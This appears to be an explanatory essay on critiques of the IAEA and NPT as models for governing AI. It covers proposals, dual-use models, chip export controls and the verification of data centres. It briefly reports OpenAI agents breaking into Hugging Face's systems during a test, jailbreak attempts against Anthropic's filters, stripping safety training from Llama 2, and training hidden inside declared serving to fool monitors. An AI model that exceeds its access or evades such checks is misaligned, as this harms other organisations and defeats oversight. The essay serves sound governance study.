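# Why "AI is not like nukes": critiques of the IAEA and NPT as models for governing AI

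## How the nuclear regime works and who proposed copying it for AI

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is an intergovernmental body in Vienna that promotes peaceful uses of nuclear technology and checks that states do not divert it to weapons. Nearly every country has joined the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970. Five of them agreed not to pass on their nuclear weapons, and the rest agreed not to have any. Since 2023, company heads, UN officials and former political leaders have suggested that governments control advanced artificial intelligence (AI) through a similar agency or treaty. Critics answer that AI is unsuited to this approach because it is software, has uses almost everywhere in the economy, and is built by private companies. Much of the dispute is about which features of the nuclear regime make it work.

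### The agency, the treaty and the chain of checks

The IAEA is more than ten years older than the NPT. President Eisenhower proposed it in his "Atoms for Peace" speech of 1953, and governments founded it in 1957. *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (Afina and Lewis, 2023) summarises the agency's statute as charging it with promoting nuclear energy for peace, health and prosperity and with ensuring, as far as possible, that nobody uses it for military purposes. The agency's safeguards are the accounting, monitoring and inspections by which it checks that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. In the early years they covered only what a state agreed to submit, often a reactor or a batch of fuel that a supplier had sold on that condition. The NPT extended them to all the peaceful nuclear material in a country. Most of the inspection rights people mean by "an IAEA for AI" therefore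 come from the treaty, and an AI agency without a similar treaty would be more like the IAEA of 1960.

The treaty is a bargain between two classes of state. Article I bars the five that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) from giving nuclear weapons to anyone or helping other states make them. Under Article II, every other party agrees not to make or acquire them. Article III requires those other parties to accept IAEA safeguards, and it forbids any party to export nuclear material, or the equipment for producing it, to a state without the bomb unless safeguards apply. In return, Article IV affirms a right to civil nuclear energy and obliges parties that can share the technology to do so, and Article VI commits all parties to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. States without the bomb have complained for decades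 that the five have not kept their side of Article VI. Even so, almost every state has joined. At the treaty's 2022 review conference, Nuclear Engineering International counted 191 parties and four states outside.

The parties to the nuclear regime have agreed to forbid nuclear explosives. Inspectors cannot search a whole country for a bomb, so they check compliance by monitoring the fissile material that every nuclear weapon needs. Fissile material can sustain a nuclear chain reaction, and in practice weapons use plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Neither can be mined, so a state has to make plutonium in reactors and separate it in reprocessing plants, or make highly enriched uranium in enrichment plants. These facilities are large, expensive and few.

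The IAEA defines a "significant quantity" as the approximate amount of nuclear material at which it cannot rule out that someone could make a bomb, allowing for losses in processing. For plutonium, this is 8 kilograms. For highly enriched uranium, which contains at least 20 per cent uranium-235, it is 25 kilograms of that isotope, or about 28 kilograms of uranium metal at the 90 per cent enrichment typical of weapons.

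Each state declares its material and keeps accounts of it, plant by plant. Over a given period the books should balance:

opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock = material unaccounted for

The remainder is rarely exactly zero, because instruments have errors and some material sticks in the pipes. Inspectors check whether it is larger than these causes can explain, and how it compares with a significant quantity. They count and weigh items themselves, put seals on containers, run cameras and take swabs. For plutonium or highly enriched uranium that has not been in a reactor, the agency's traditional goal is to detect a missing significant quantity within a month, because a state could turn it into weapon parts within weeks. Afina and Lewis add that these materials have distinctive signatures, so routine inspections can pick up minute traces and expose secret work.

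When a state breaks its agreement, the matter goes to the IAEA's 35-member Board of Governors, which reports it to the UN Security Council. The agency itself has almost no means of punishing states, so other states have to do that through sanctions or force. The Council's five permanent members, who can veto its resolutions, are the same five countries that the treaty recognizes as nuclear-weapon states. Enforcement has had mixed results, including in North Korea and Iran.

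### What the proposals would copy

The best-known proposal is OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence*, a post of 22 May 2023 by three of the company's founders, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever. They thought the world would eventually need "something like an IAEA" for efforts to build superintelligence, meaning systems dramatically more capable than human-level AI. An international authority would oversee any effort above a threshold of capability or of resources such as compute (the computing power that trains and runs models). It could inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards, and restrict how widely developers deployed systems and how they secured them. Companies would first follow such rules voluntarily, and individual countries would then adopt them. Efforts below the threshold would need no licences or audits, and each country would decide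 questions such as what an AI may say.

The post's proposal copies only the middle of the nuclear chain. Tracking compute and energy use replaces tracking fissile material, and the threshold serves the same purpose as the significant quantity. The post does not ban any object, since a project above the threshold is legal but supervised, and it does not say what would happen to a country that refused inspection. But the three founders also asked for a power the IAEA lacks, which is to hold back the deployment of a product. IAEA inspectors establish whether material is missing. They do not license reactors, and the agency's safety standards do not generally bind its members. The proposed body would be closer to a national nuclear regulator with worldwide jurisdiction.

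Three weeks later, on 12 June, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told reporters he would be "favorable" to an AI agency inspired by the IAEA, according to Xinhua's *UN chief supports creation of AI watchdog body* (2023). He liked that the IAEA is built on expert knowledge and has some regulatory functions, though he granted that these are limited. He announced only an advisory body, and the bodies the UN has set up since then have no inspectors either. Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026) describes a scientific panel of 40 experts, which published its first report on 1 July 2026, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance that met in Geneva a few days later. This arrangement is closer to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which Afina and Lewis had recommended in 2023 as a better model than the IAEA.

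In 2025 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, called for an international research project modeled on CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory, an institute like the IAEA to monitor unsafe projects, and a broader, UN-like body to decide how the world should use the results. He would copy only the monitoring from the nuclear regime. He said in Axios' *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards* (2025) that rules for AI work only when most nations agree to them, and that agreement was getting harder. By July 2026 he was asking for a framework for testing the most advanced models, which the United States could start alone and which might later grow into shared international standards. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety* remarked that it was unclear why rivals, especially China, would heed an American standards body.

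Altman has moved in the same direction. In May 2026, OpenAI floated the idea of a governance body led by the United States with China as a member, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026). In July, he proposed a forum that would set standards, analyse risks impartially and give countries and companies access to the technology if they followed the rules, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026). Article IV of the NPT likewise offers access in exchange for restraint, a bargain that was absent from the 2023 post. At the UN Security Council on 23 September, he called for rapid reporting of incidents and common standards for testing models, so that countries could compare evidence and verify compliance (Stanciuc, *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*, 2026).

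Six days before that meeting, *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (Robinson and Üzümcü, 2026) argued more generally that states have governed global risks before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases, and must now do the same for AI. Mary Robinson is a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü once headed the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. Robinson has long been more interested in a treaty than in an inspectorate. As chair of The Elders, a group of former leaders, she had already called for binding, globally agreed rules in place of voluntary deals between companies and a few governments. She and Üzümcü also endorsed a 2025 campaign for AI "red lines". The Hans India's *World Leaders and AI Pioneers Urge UN to Establish Binding Global AI* lists possible bans, including on lethal autonomous weapons, self-replicating systems and AI in nuclear command.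 Such a list would give the parties to a treaty something specific to forbid, which OpenAI's post did not.

Academic proposals copy the treaty's bargain more openly. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, a 2025 literature review by the peace researcher Sophia Hatz of Uppsala University, describes two of them. Under O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", participating states would regulate their own frontier developers, share the benefits of AI broadly and together deny essential inputs to states that stayed out. The "NPT+" proposed by Emery-Xu and colleagues combines limited proliferation of advanced AI with norms of use and benefit-sharing.

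### Three different claims

People who say AI is like nuclear weapons may be making a claim about danger, controls or history, and the evidence for each is different.

The comparison with nuclear weapons rests partly on the claim that AI could do harm on the scale of a nuclear war. Industry leaders signed a Center for AI Safety statement to roughly that effect in May 2023, and The Elders cited it in their own appeal. Afina and Lewis rejected the claim in June 2023. They argued that nuclear weapons posed a known and quantifiable threat after Hiroshima and Nagasaki, whereas there was "no hard scientific evidence" of a catastrophic risk from AI, and that talk of one drew attention away from harms already under way. In September 2026 the UN Security Council held its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. Two months earlier, OpenAI's agents had broken into the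 systems of another company, Hugging Face, during an internal test. The break-in was far less serious than a nuclear war, but it makes it hard to call loss of control purely hypothetical.

The claim that safeguards, thresholds and inspections would work on AI as they do on uranium does not follow from the claim about danger. Germs can kill on an enormous scale, and the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans their use as weapons, yet it has no inspectorate, partly because equipment for making weapons is so hard to distinguish from equipment for making vaccines. A great danger gives states a reason to want controls, but it does not guarantee that there is anything for inspectors to count. Afina and Lewis focus on this problem, arguing that software anyone can copy has no bottleneck comparable to fissile material for inspectors to monitor, an argument that does not depend on their view of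 the danger.

The historical claim is much weaker. It holds only that people who govern AI can learn something from the nuclear age, even if AI doesn't resemble nuclear weapons and the nuclear institutions don't fit it. Daley's *Proving the Negative* (2026) describes the talks of early 1963 on a comprehensive ban on nuclear tests. The United States was asking for seven on-site inspections a year, and the Soviet Union would accept three. They never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that summer didn't cover underground tests. The Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust* takes a more hopeful lesson from 1996, when a single state could block the text of a full test ban and Australia got around the deadlock by taking the draft to the UN General Assembly. On this view, a country with no leading AI company could play a similar part in verifying an AI agreement.

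Hatz's review is the fullest defence of this third use. She searched two academic databases, a preprint server and the web for English-language work, screened titles, abstracts and introductions, and followed up reference lists. She included works that explicitly drew on the nuclear domain to discuss AI risks or governance. She excluded those that barely engaged with a nuclear case or theory, made no recommendations, or only proposed extending existing law to particular uses such as AI-enabled weapons. The remaining 43 works cover the early years of a transformative technology, strategy between rival powers, international institutions and agreements, and domestic safety regulation.

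Hatz knows the differences that critics list: AI is a general-purpose technology, it is digital and hard to detect, companies rather than states lead its development, people disagree about the risks, and it changes fast. She replies that much of the literature does not need the two technologies to be alike. Some authors borrow concepts, as Hendrycks and colleagues do when they rework mutual assured destruction into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which the threat of attacks on AI infrastructure deters any one power from seeking dominance. Others look for mistakes to avoid, such as the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American scheme for international control of atomic energy that the Soviet Union rejected because, in one reading, it saw an attempt to cement American dominance. The US-led bodies of 2026 invite the same suspicion. Others cite the bold proposals of the 1940s to open discussion of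 an international monopoly over AI's key resources. Hatz also argues that finding out that a nuclear policy would fail for AI is itself a lesson, and that the differences between the technologies make this lesson possible.

This is a good answer to anyone who wants to drop the comparison altogether, but it gives less support to an IAEA for AI. Her selection criteria favour authors who already find nuclear history instructive, so the figure of 43 measures interest in the analogy, not its soundness. She also reports that most of the works in her sample that discuss the IAEA as a model stress its limits, and her own example of a useful negative lesson is the criticism of an IAEA for AI. She defends the value of nuclear history but leaves the critics' case against copying nuclear controls largely unanswered.

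Her argument does show, though, that a difference between AI and nuclear weapons counts against the IAEA or the NPT as a model only if the nuclear regime depends on the feature that AI lacks. Hatz finds in several of the works the objection that AI has had no Hiroshima and so there is no consensus about its risks. But shock alone did not produce the IAEA or the NPT. The Baruch Plan failed when Hiroshima was a recent memory, and the IAEA came twelve years after the bombing and the NPT twenty-three. In Hatz's account, Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the treaty came about because the superpowers had become vulnerable to each other and found a common interest in keeping the bomb from spreading. If they are right, Washington and Beijing lack a common interest of that kind in AI, and a catastrophe might not create one. The inspectors' accounts, by contrast, depend entirely on a scarce material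 that someone can measure, and on prior agreement about what the parties may not build with it.

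## Whether dangerous AI can be separated from ordinary commercial AI

The NPT lets a country build nuclear power stations but not bombs. Inspectors can enforce that rule only if they can tell the two activities apart early enough for other states to react. Several critics of an IAEA for AI argue that nobody could draw the same distinction in AI, because the models that might help someone do great harm are the same ones companies sell to everybody.

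### One model for the chemist and the poisoner

*Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025) is by Michael Horowitz, a University of Pennsylvania professor, and Lauren Kahn. They argue that nuclear fission has one application that matters greatly in world politics and a modest civil role, supplying less than a tenth of the world's energy, whereas AI is a general-purpose technology useful across most of the economy. Armed forces will use AI too, but often for tasks such as decision support, and Horowitz and Kahn conclude that it is not a weapon. They grant that a model might teach an unskilled person how to make a weapon of mass destruction, though they consider this uncertain. They add that having more physics PhDs also helps a country towards such weapons, and that governments do not regulate doctorates as they regulate arms.

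The comparison with doctorates is the weakest part of this argument. Training a physicist takes years and produces one person, who may refuse to help, whereas a model can advise many people at once. Governments also restrict advanced training when they are worried enough. In 2006, the UN Security Council called on states to prevent specialised teaching of Iranian nationals in subjects that would contribute to Iran's sensitive nuclear work.

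Klyman and Piliero (2024) argue in *AI and the A-bomb* that a country can generate nuclear power without enrichment or reprocessing, the two processes that lead to a bomb. It can buy reactor fuel abroad, burn it in a light-water reactor and store the spent fuel. According to Klyman and Piliero, the United States pursues such arrangements with nearly 50 countries, which receive fuel and agree not to enrich.

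Critics of the nuclear analogy say AI has no "mode" that separates peaceful systems from harmful ones. The system that helps a scientist synthesise a new drug could also help a terrorist make a neurotoxin. To help a chemist design a non-toxic drug that acts on one target in the brain, a model needs information about what enters the brain, what nerves depend on and what makes a molecule toxic. A poisoner needs the same information to find a toxic compound. A nuclear power company can do without its own enrichment plant, but the model has no equivalent part that developers can remove. Stripping out information about toxicity would also make the model less useful to the chemist.

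A test from June 2026 supports this. Anthropic, a leading AI company, asked several models to predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of the outer shell of a type of virus that doctors use to deliver gene therapies. The designs came from a biotechnology firm and were unpublished, so the models could not have looked up the results. Anthropic's most capable models beat specialised protein models, although nobody had explicitly trained them for the task. It is hard for developers to leave out a capability that they did not deliberately put in. Anthropic presented the result both as a promising step for gene therapy and as a warning, since the same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus.

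### Value that rises by degrees

Horowitz and Kahn also argue that a state's first nuclear weapon changes its position at once, even if the weapon is old and crude. They cite the Israeli and American strikes of June 2025 on Natanz and Fordow, which aimed to stop Iran from getting a first weapon. AI is more like the combustion engine or the aircraft carrier, whose value to a state depends on quality and quantity. An AI inspectorate would therefore have to choose a threshold on a continuous scale and justify it. Horowitz and Kahn add that guarding the best models will not achieve much if free models slightly behind them are good enough for most businesses, criminals and armies.

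The contrast between nuclear weapons and AI is real but overstated. Iran's enrichment programme gave it bargaining power for two decades even though it had no bomb. And a technology can gain value smoothly while a particular danger arrives suddenly. A model that can carry out most of the steps of a cyberattack may be of little use to an amateur until it can also do the last one. Anthropic decided in the spring of 2026 that its models had reached such a threshold, and without needing a theory of strategic value, it gave the first of them, Claude Mythos Preview, only to a limited group of organisations that defend or maintain critical software.

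Horowitz and Kahn allow one exception, superintelligence, which might have an all-or-nothing effect if it gave its creator a lasting lead, though they call the concept ambiguous and unproven. OpenAI's founders had proposed their version of the IAEA specifically for superintelligence. The argument that AI's effects are a matter of degree is therefore a much stronger objection to a nuclear-style regime for all AI than to the OpenAI proposal that made the idea famous.

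Believing that AI is an all-or-nothing prize has its own dangers. *Today's AI Threat*, from Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC), warns that equating AI with nuclear attack may revive the thinking behind the worst moments of the arms race. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, gives the example of a commission that advises the US Congress on China, which in 2024 recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project and "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" advanced AI. People who compare AI with the bomb to argue for restraint cannot stop others from using the same comparison to argue for a race.

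### Companies that earn money by spreading it

Governments built the first atomic bombs and most of the early reactors. By Klyman and Piliero's count, firms produced 51 notable AI models in 2023 and governments produced two. The models that alarmed governments in 2026, including the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, also came from firms.

AI companies make money from wide use of their models. A reactor seller can do good business without selling reprocessing plants, but an AI company sells the model's abilities themselves, and having more customers makes it easier to pay for the next model. Horowitz and Kahn think this makes it even harder to stop models from spreading, which is already difficult because software is easy to copy. Anthropic, which talks about danger more than most of its competitors, described the June launch of its Fable 5 model as a step towards bringing advanced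 AI to "as many users as possible", as quickly and as safely as it could.

The journalist Derek Thompson asked Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, why private companies may build AI for profit if it is just like nuclear weapons, which American law does not let them build. Thompson had some reason to ask, because Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had recently likened the sale of advanced chips to China to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". Clark answered that AI is like a factory that makes cars, scooters, animals and nuclear weapons all at the same time, and that society has to decide how to govern the factory and its products. Clark thereby conceded most of the critics' point about generality. His answer also suggests that a regulator would have to sort what AI produces, because counting what goes into it would not be enough.

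Gibbons is more concerned with who makes the decision. She compares the American president, who alone can order a nuclear launch, with the heads of AI companies, who alone decide whether to release a model that could eventually harm millions of people. She notes that a warhead kills directly, whereas the harm from a model comes later, when people use it maliciously at scale. She also quotes a recent *Foreign Affairs* article on the nuclear analogy, which says that nothing in the nuclear world is like the public release of a "generally usable, improvable, and potentially transformative capability". She still thinks the comparison is useful as a warning about concentrated power. Most Americans are uncomfortable with the president's sole authority, according to polling she cites, and members of Congress have proposed limits on it.

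Events in June 2026 showed that company heads do not always decide alone. On June 12, the US government barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from using Fable 5 or its sister model Mythos 5, inside or outside the country, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). To comply, the company switched both models off for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called this the first known American use of export-control powers of this kind. Two weeks later, the government let a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers resume using Mythos 5, while Fable 5 stayed restricted, according to Fortune (2026). It lifted the controls on both models at the end of the month, after Anthropic had added safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and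 Fable models*.

A government can evidently overrule an AI company within hours, so private ownership does not put the technology beyond state control. But the order came after the release, and it worked because the models ran on computers Anthropic controlled. It was also one country giving orders to its own company. An international regime would need every government with such a company to do the same. Klyman and Piliero point to the Outer Space Treaty as a precedent. It makes states responsible for what their companies do in space, which gives governments a reason to regulate them. The NPT has never needed such a rule as much, because the most sensitive nuclear plants have mostly belonged to states or to companies under close state control.

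### A line that negotiators drew

In *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, Elisabeth Röhrlich, a University of Vienna historian who has written a history of the IAEA, disputes the critics' claim that nuclear technology, unlike AI, has hard lines between peaceful and dangerous uses. She argues that most proliferation crises were disputes about where the line lay. States set the thresholds through political, legal and technical bargaining rather than finding them in the technology, and they adopted the instruments they could agree on, which were not always the most reliable ones. Even Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" was partly an attempt to shift public attention from military to peaceful uses of the atom.

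The physics of enrichment supports her, because most of the work goes into the first few per cent. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent of the isotope uranium-235. A plant that has enriched it to 5 per cent, a normal level for power-station fuel, has done roughly 70 per cent of the work of reaching the 90 per cent typical of weapons. At 20 per cent it has done about nine-tenths. A country with a civil enrichment plant is therefore much closer to a bomb than Klyman and Piliero's example implies. They are also wrong to say that reprocessing has no peaceful purpose, since France reprocesses spent fuel to make new fuel. Iran has long claimed a right to enrich under Article IV of the NPT, and American governments have long denied that the article grants one. The 2015 nuclear deal set a negotiated limit of 3.67 per cent.

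India's 1974 test is an even plainer case. The device used plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, and India called the test a peaceful nuclear explosion. The NPT, which India never joined, had already addressed this problem. A device for digging canals would be practically identical to a bomb, so Article II forbids states without nuclear weapons to acquire any nuclear explosive, whatever its purpose. Article V still promised them the benefits of peaceful explosions, with the nuclear-weapon states supplying the devices, but the nuclear powers later abandoned the practice.

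Röhrlich's reply therefore refutes the idea that AI needs a natural dividing line before anyone can govern it, but it does not show that a workable line is available. Diplomats negotiating over Iran could argue about an enrichment percentage, and inspectors could measure whatever level they agreed on. The world lost almost nothing by giving up nuclear canal-digging. With AI, the harm in the chemist's case depends on who is asking and why, which inspectors cannot measure by examining the model, and the chemist would lose a great deal if the model were banned.

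### Drawing the line by size, by capability or by customer

Governments could avoid the problem by regulating the most advanced models whatever their purpose, as OpenAI proposed in 2023. Amodei's 2026 essay starts from the premise that every new technology has beneficial and harmful uses, and Anthropic published a legislative proposal on testing frontier models alongside it. The disagreement is narrower than the articles' titles suggest, since even Klyman and Piliero accept that a regime might control who can build cutting-edge models, given how few can afford to.

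A size threshold exempts small developers and ordinary users of older models, but it doesn't separate dangerous AI from commercial AI, because the largest models are also the most valuable products. The payments company Stripe reported that Fable 5 made a change across 50 million lines of code in a day, which would have taken a team over two months by hand. Civil industry has very little use for uranium enriched to 90 per cent, so restricting it costs little. Keeping the best AI models from the public would be expensive, and companies would have strong reasons to fight such a rule. Testing models before release, as Anthropic proposes, costs less, but somebody has to decide what to do with a model that fails.

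Anthropic's answer is to sell one model in two forms. *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026), published on 9 November, says that the two are the same underlying model. Fable 5.2 has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to all users. *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics* (Gangwar, 2026) explains that Mythos 5.2 lacks those safeguards. Only authorised organisations can use Mythos 5.2, and those working on beneficial applications in cybersecurity or biomedicine apply for access through a verification programme.

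Anthropic described the mechanism when it launched the first pair in June. Separate AI systems called classifiers filter the requests users send to Fable. If one detects a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, a weaker model answers instead, and the user is told. Anthropic set the filters broadly, so most biology and chemistry questions went to the weaker model, including harmless ones. Klyman and Piliero's chemist and their poisoner got the same treatment, because the classifier checks only the request. The chemist can apply for fuller access by showing who they are and where they work. Anthropic also planned to give biologists a version with the biology filter off and the cybersecurity filter still on.

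The company separates customers rather than technologies, which supports the critics' view that the technology itself can't be divided into dangerous and ordinary AI. But the restrictions disrupted ordinary use less than the critics' argument would suggest. The filters were triggered in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions, so for most people the restricted model was as good as the unrestricted one. AI may be useful in nearly every field but exceptionally dangerous in only a few. However, the figure is an average, and the filters weigh heavily on the biologists and security researchers whose work the company most wants to help.

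Fable's customers get answers without holding the model, much as a country that buys reactor fuel and agrees not to enrich uranium gets electricity without holding the means to make a bomb. The NPT also distinguishes between countries as well as materials, since it lets five of them keep nuclear weapons that the other members must forgo. An international agency could conceivably inspect a system like Anthropic's by testing the filters and checking how the company verifies its customers, the way bank supervisors check a bank's controls on money laundering. At present the company largely decides for itself which uses to restrict, and it has said it wants to narrow the filters as soon as it can.

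The filters are also fallible. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a trick that unlocks all of the model's forbidden abilities, but the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief first test. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to rule out such jailbreaks and aims to make them slow and costly. The company understood the government's 12 June order to be a response to a narrower jailbreak. It objected that the technique had found only a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak.

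Filters cannot identify some misuse by its subject matter. Klyman and Piliero's other example is a program that helps businesses write mass emails but could also write disinformation for networks of fake accounts. A classifier can recognise a question about viruses, but a persuasive message about an election looks much the same whether a campaign volunteer or a foreign intelligence service ordered it. Checking customers would not help much either, because almost anyone may have a legitimate reason to write persuasive emails. Klyman and Piliero instead propose that the United States and China jointly pledge to limit the use of AI in influence operations, citing as precedent the 2015 promise by Presidents Obama and Xi not to steal intellectual property by hacking.

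Selling supervised access also assumes that customers cannot get the same abilities elsewhere, since a poisoner who can download a good enough model does not need to apply to Anthropic. In 2024, Klyman and Piliero observed that many models just one generation behind the best were free to download, and that anyone with a little money could train the guardrails out of them. Abilities can also leak through distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on Fable's answers and may then release it without safeguards. Anthropic uses filters to detect this.

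## Whether AI chips can be controlled as uranium and plutonium are

To keep others from building equally capable models, governments would have to withhold something that training requires. Nuclear suppliers kept most countries from making bombs partly by refusing to sell them materials and equipment. Advanced chips are AI's closest equivalent to those materials, but critics and defenders of an IAEA for AI disagree about how similar the two are.

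### The cartel argument

In their AI Frontiers article, Horowitz and Kahn describe the nuclear regime as essentially an export cartel. Its members supply countries that want electricity and refuse countries that want weapons. Such a cartel needs an excludable input, one that its holders can deny to others and that has no ready substitute. Plutonium and enriched uranium qualify, and Horowitz and Kahn find nothing in AI that does. Algorithms and trained models are information, which people can copy indefinitely. Compute comes closest, because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the advanced chips on machines from one Dutch company, ASML. But smugglers already get chips past export controls, and developers keep finding ways to do more with fewer chips. Horowitz and Kahn also expect Chinese firms to learn to make advanced chips in time, especially since the controls give them a reason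 to try.

Afina and Lewis are more concerned with detection. Nuclear work leaves traces, but a computer used to train a dangerous model looks the same afterwards as one used to forecast the weather.

Trained models are also hard to control because they are easy to copy. A model consists of its weights, which are numbers in a file, so another copy needs only storage space, whereas each additional bomb needs several more kilograms of plutonium. Klyman and Piliero accept that governments can control chips, which are a finite physical input, but think it will be next to impossible to stop finished models from spreading.

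Horowitz and Kahn oversimplify when they say that nuclear technology depends on geographically concentrated raw materials, because uranium ore is fairly common. The ability to enrich uranium or separate plutonium is scarce, but it has leaked too. The Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands in the 1970s, and his network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Yet Libya gave up its programme and Iran still has no bomb. A cartel of suppliers can let some technology leak and still slow its targets by decades, so chip smuggling alone doesn't prove that chips are useless as a point of control.

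### Chips as the scarce ingredient

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the fullest case for control through chips. It argues that large clusters are detectable, because 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draw more than 25 megawatts even before cooling. It also argues that access to chips can be denied, because whoever holds one can disconnect other users, and two people can't use the same capacity at once. Inspectors can count chips and rate their speed. Very few firms make them, and the supply is more concentrated than that of nuclear equipment. Each of the dual-use goods on the list of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting states, has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, whereas some steps in making chips are done by only one firm.

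Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, describe a supply chain that is still narrow. Only ASML makes the lithography machines for the most advanced chips, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory, and TSMC makes almost all the advanced logic chips. If all else failed, they argue, governments could halt production, because they would have to close only a handful of plants.

Sastry and colleagues compare the production chains for uranium and AI. Miners and mills turn uranium ore into yellowcake, and enrichment plants turn that into reactor fuel or bomb material. Factories turn raw materials into chips, and developers use the chips to train a model. Both processes are long and expensive, and both can be monitored. However, Sastry and colleagues concede in a footnote that chips really correspond to centrifuges rather than uranium, data centres to enrichment plants, and data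 to the material going through the plants.

IAEA inspectors track nuclear material, and if someone removes plutonium, the records no longer match the amount present. Inspectors could keep similar records of chips, but these would show only that the chips were where their owner said they were. Inspectors would need a different kind of check to find out what the chips had computed.

Sastry and colleagues admit other limits. Chips aren't radioactive, so customs officers can't detect them as they detect nuclear material. A capable model also has many more uses than enriched uranium. Their most serious reservation is about published weights. Information about bomb design has leaked without creating many nuclear powers, because the builder still needs fissile material. But someone who downloads a model's weights doesn't have to train the model, which is the expensive step. Running a model may take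 only a few dozen chips, and researchers removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 Chat with one chip and $200. Sastry and colleagues therefore want controls in place before dangerous weights are widely available.

### What worked in arms control

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, compares how well verification has worked in practice under three types of agreement. Baker did the work as a contractor for OpenAI's policy research team. Under nonproliferation treaties, the IAEA checks declared nuclear material. Under arms limitation treaties, Washington and Moscow counted each other's missiles by satellite and later also on site. For nuclear test bans, a network of about 300 stations detects sound waves and airborne particles from explosions.

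The strongest inspection system of each type has had no known major failures, but weaker earlier systems have failed. Under the IAEA's original NPT safeguards, inspectors missed secret facilities in Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria because the safeguards were designed to check declared sites. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors learned that Iraq had come close to building a bomb, and had done some of the work in buildings next to the ones they had been visiting. States then agreed on an Additional Protocol, which gave the agency wider powers to look for undeclared activity in countries that accepted it.

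Baker concludes that checking AI treaties could become about as hard as the checks that succeeded in arms control, on these conditions:

- Engineers develop ways of checking chips that protect the owners' secrets, resist tampering and don't cost too much.
- Governments set up a limited inspection system early, with legal powers that they can extend quickly when they want more.
- The rules cover only AI development that needs very large numbers of specialised chips in data centres, and ordinary chips offer no way around them.

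Baker has good precedents for inspections that protect secrets. Under the New START treaty, Russian and American inspectors counted each other's warheads while soft covers hid the design. The record of success is only partly reassuring, though, because few states have tried to evade the strongest systems. Iran is the only country known to have pursued a weapons programme while under the Additional Protocol, and neither Washington nor Moscow seems to have tried to hide a large extra arsenal. The failures are more instructive because they happened at undeclared sites, which an AI inspectorate would probably struggle to detect too.

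### Data centres that nobody declares

Koopmanschap and Barten, writing about AI, reach a similar conclusion. They think inspectors could monitor the chips at declared sites and track new ones from the factory, but that undeclared existing chips get much harder to find as the sites holding them get smaller.

Koopmanschap and Barten measure the size of a data centre in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing capacity of one H100 chip. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks too large for the building. One program for recognising data centres in satellite images found every site in its sample above 10 megawatts and none below. The cooling units at a site with 1,000 H100-equivalents look like those of a hospital or a supermarket, and a site with 100 fits into a 12-metre container. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out that a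 site with 10,000 to 100,000 would go undetected if its owner deliberately hid it. They caution that the 10,000 figure rests on a single open study and that intelligence agencies may be better at finding sites.

The strictest proposals would require finding sites far smaller than this. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose researchers fear that superintelligence would lead to human extinction. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval for those above 10^22. Within 120 days, states would have to move every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, into declared and monitored sites. Scher and colleagues chose 16 because that many H100s would need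 about two years to reach the 10^24 limit.

That cluster is about 600 times smaller than the ones satellites can reliably find. Scher and colleagues expect the search to become difficult below 100 chips, and they would rely on sales records, interviews with technicians and whistleblowers. These ordinary police methods could work well where a government wants to find the chips, but much less well where it is hiding them, which is the case an international inspectorate exists to catch.

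### Prototypes of a chip inspection

Inspectors at declared sites would have to find out what the chips were doing without seeing a company's model weights or its customers' data. Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress on tamper-resistant monitoring inside chips, and expected it to take another two to five years. They would start by giving inspectors continuous physical access.

Some researchers have since worked on equipment that sits outside the chip. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) aims to fingerprint the data that enters and leaves a cluster without relying on a processor that both sides would have to trust. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) reports one researcher's measurements of the electric current flowing into an Nvidia H200. It cites recordings in which training is hidden inside declared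 "serving" (answering users' requests), as a cheating company might do.

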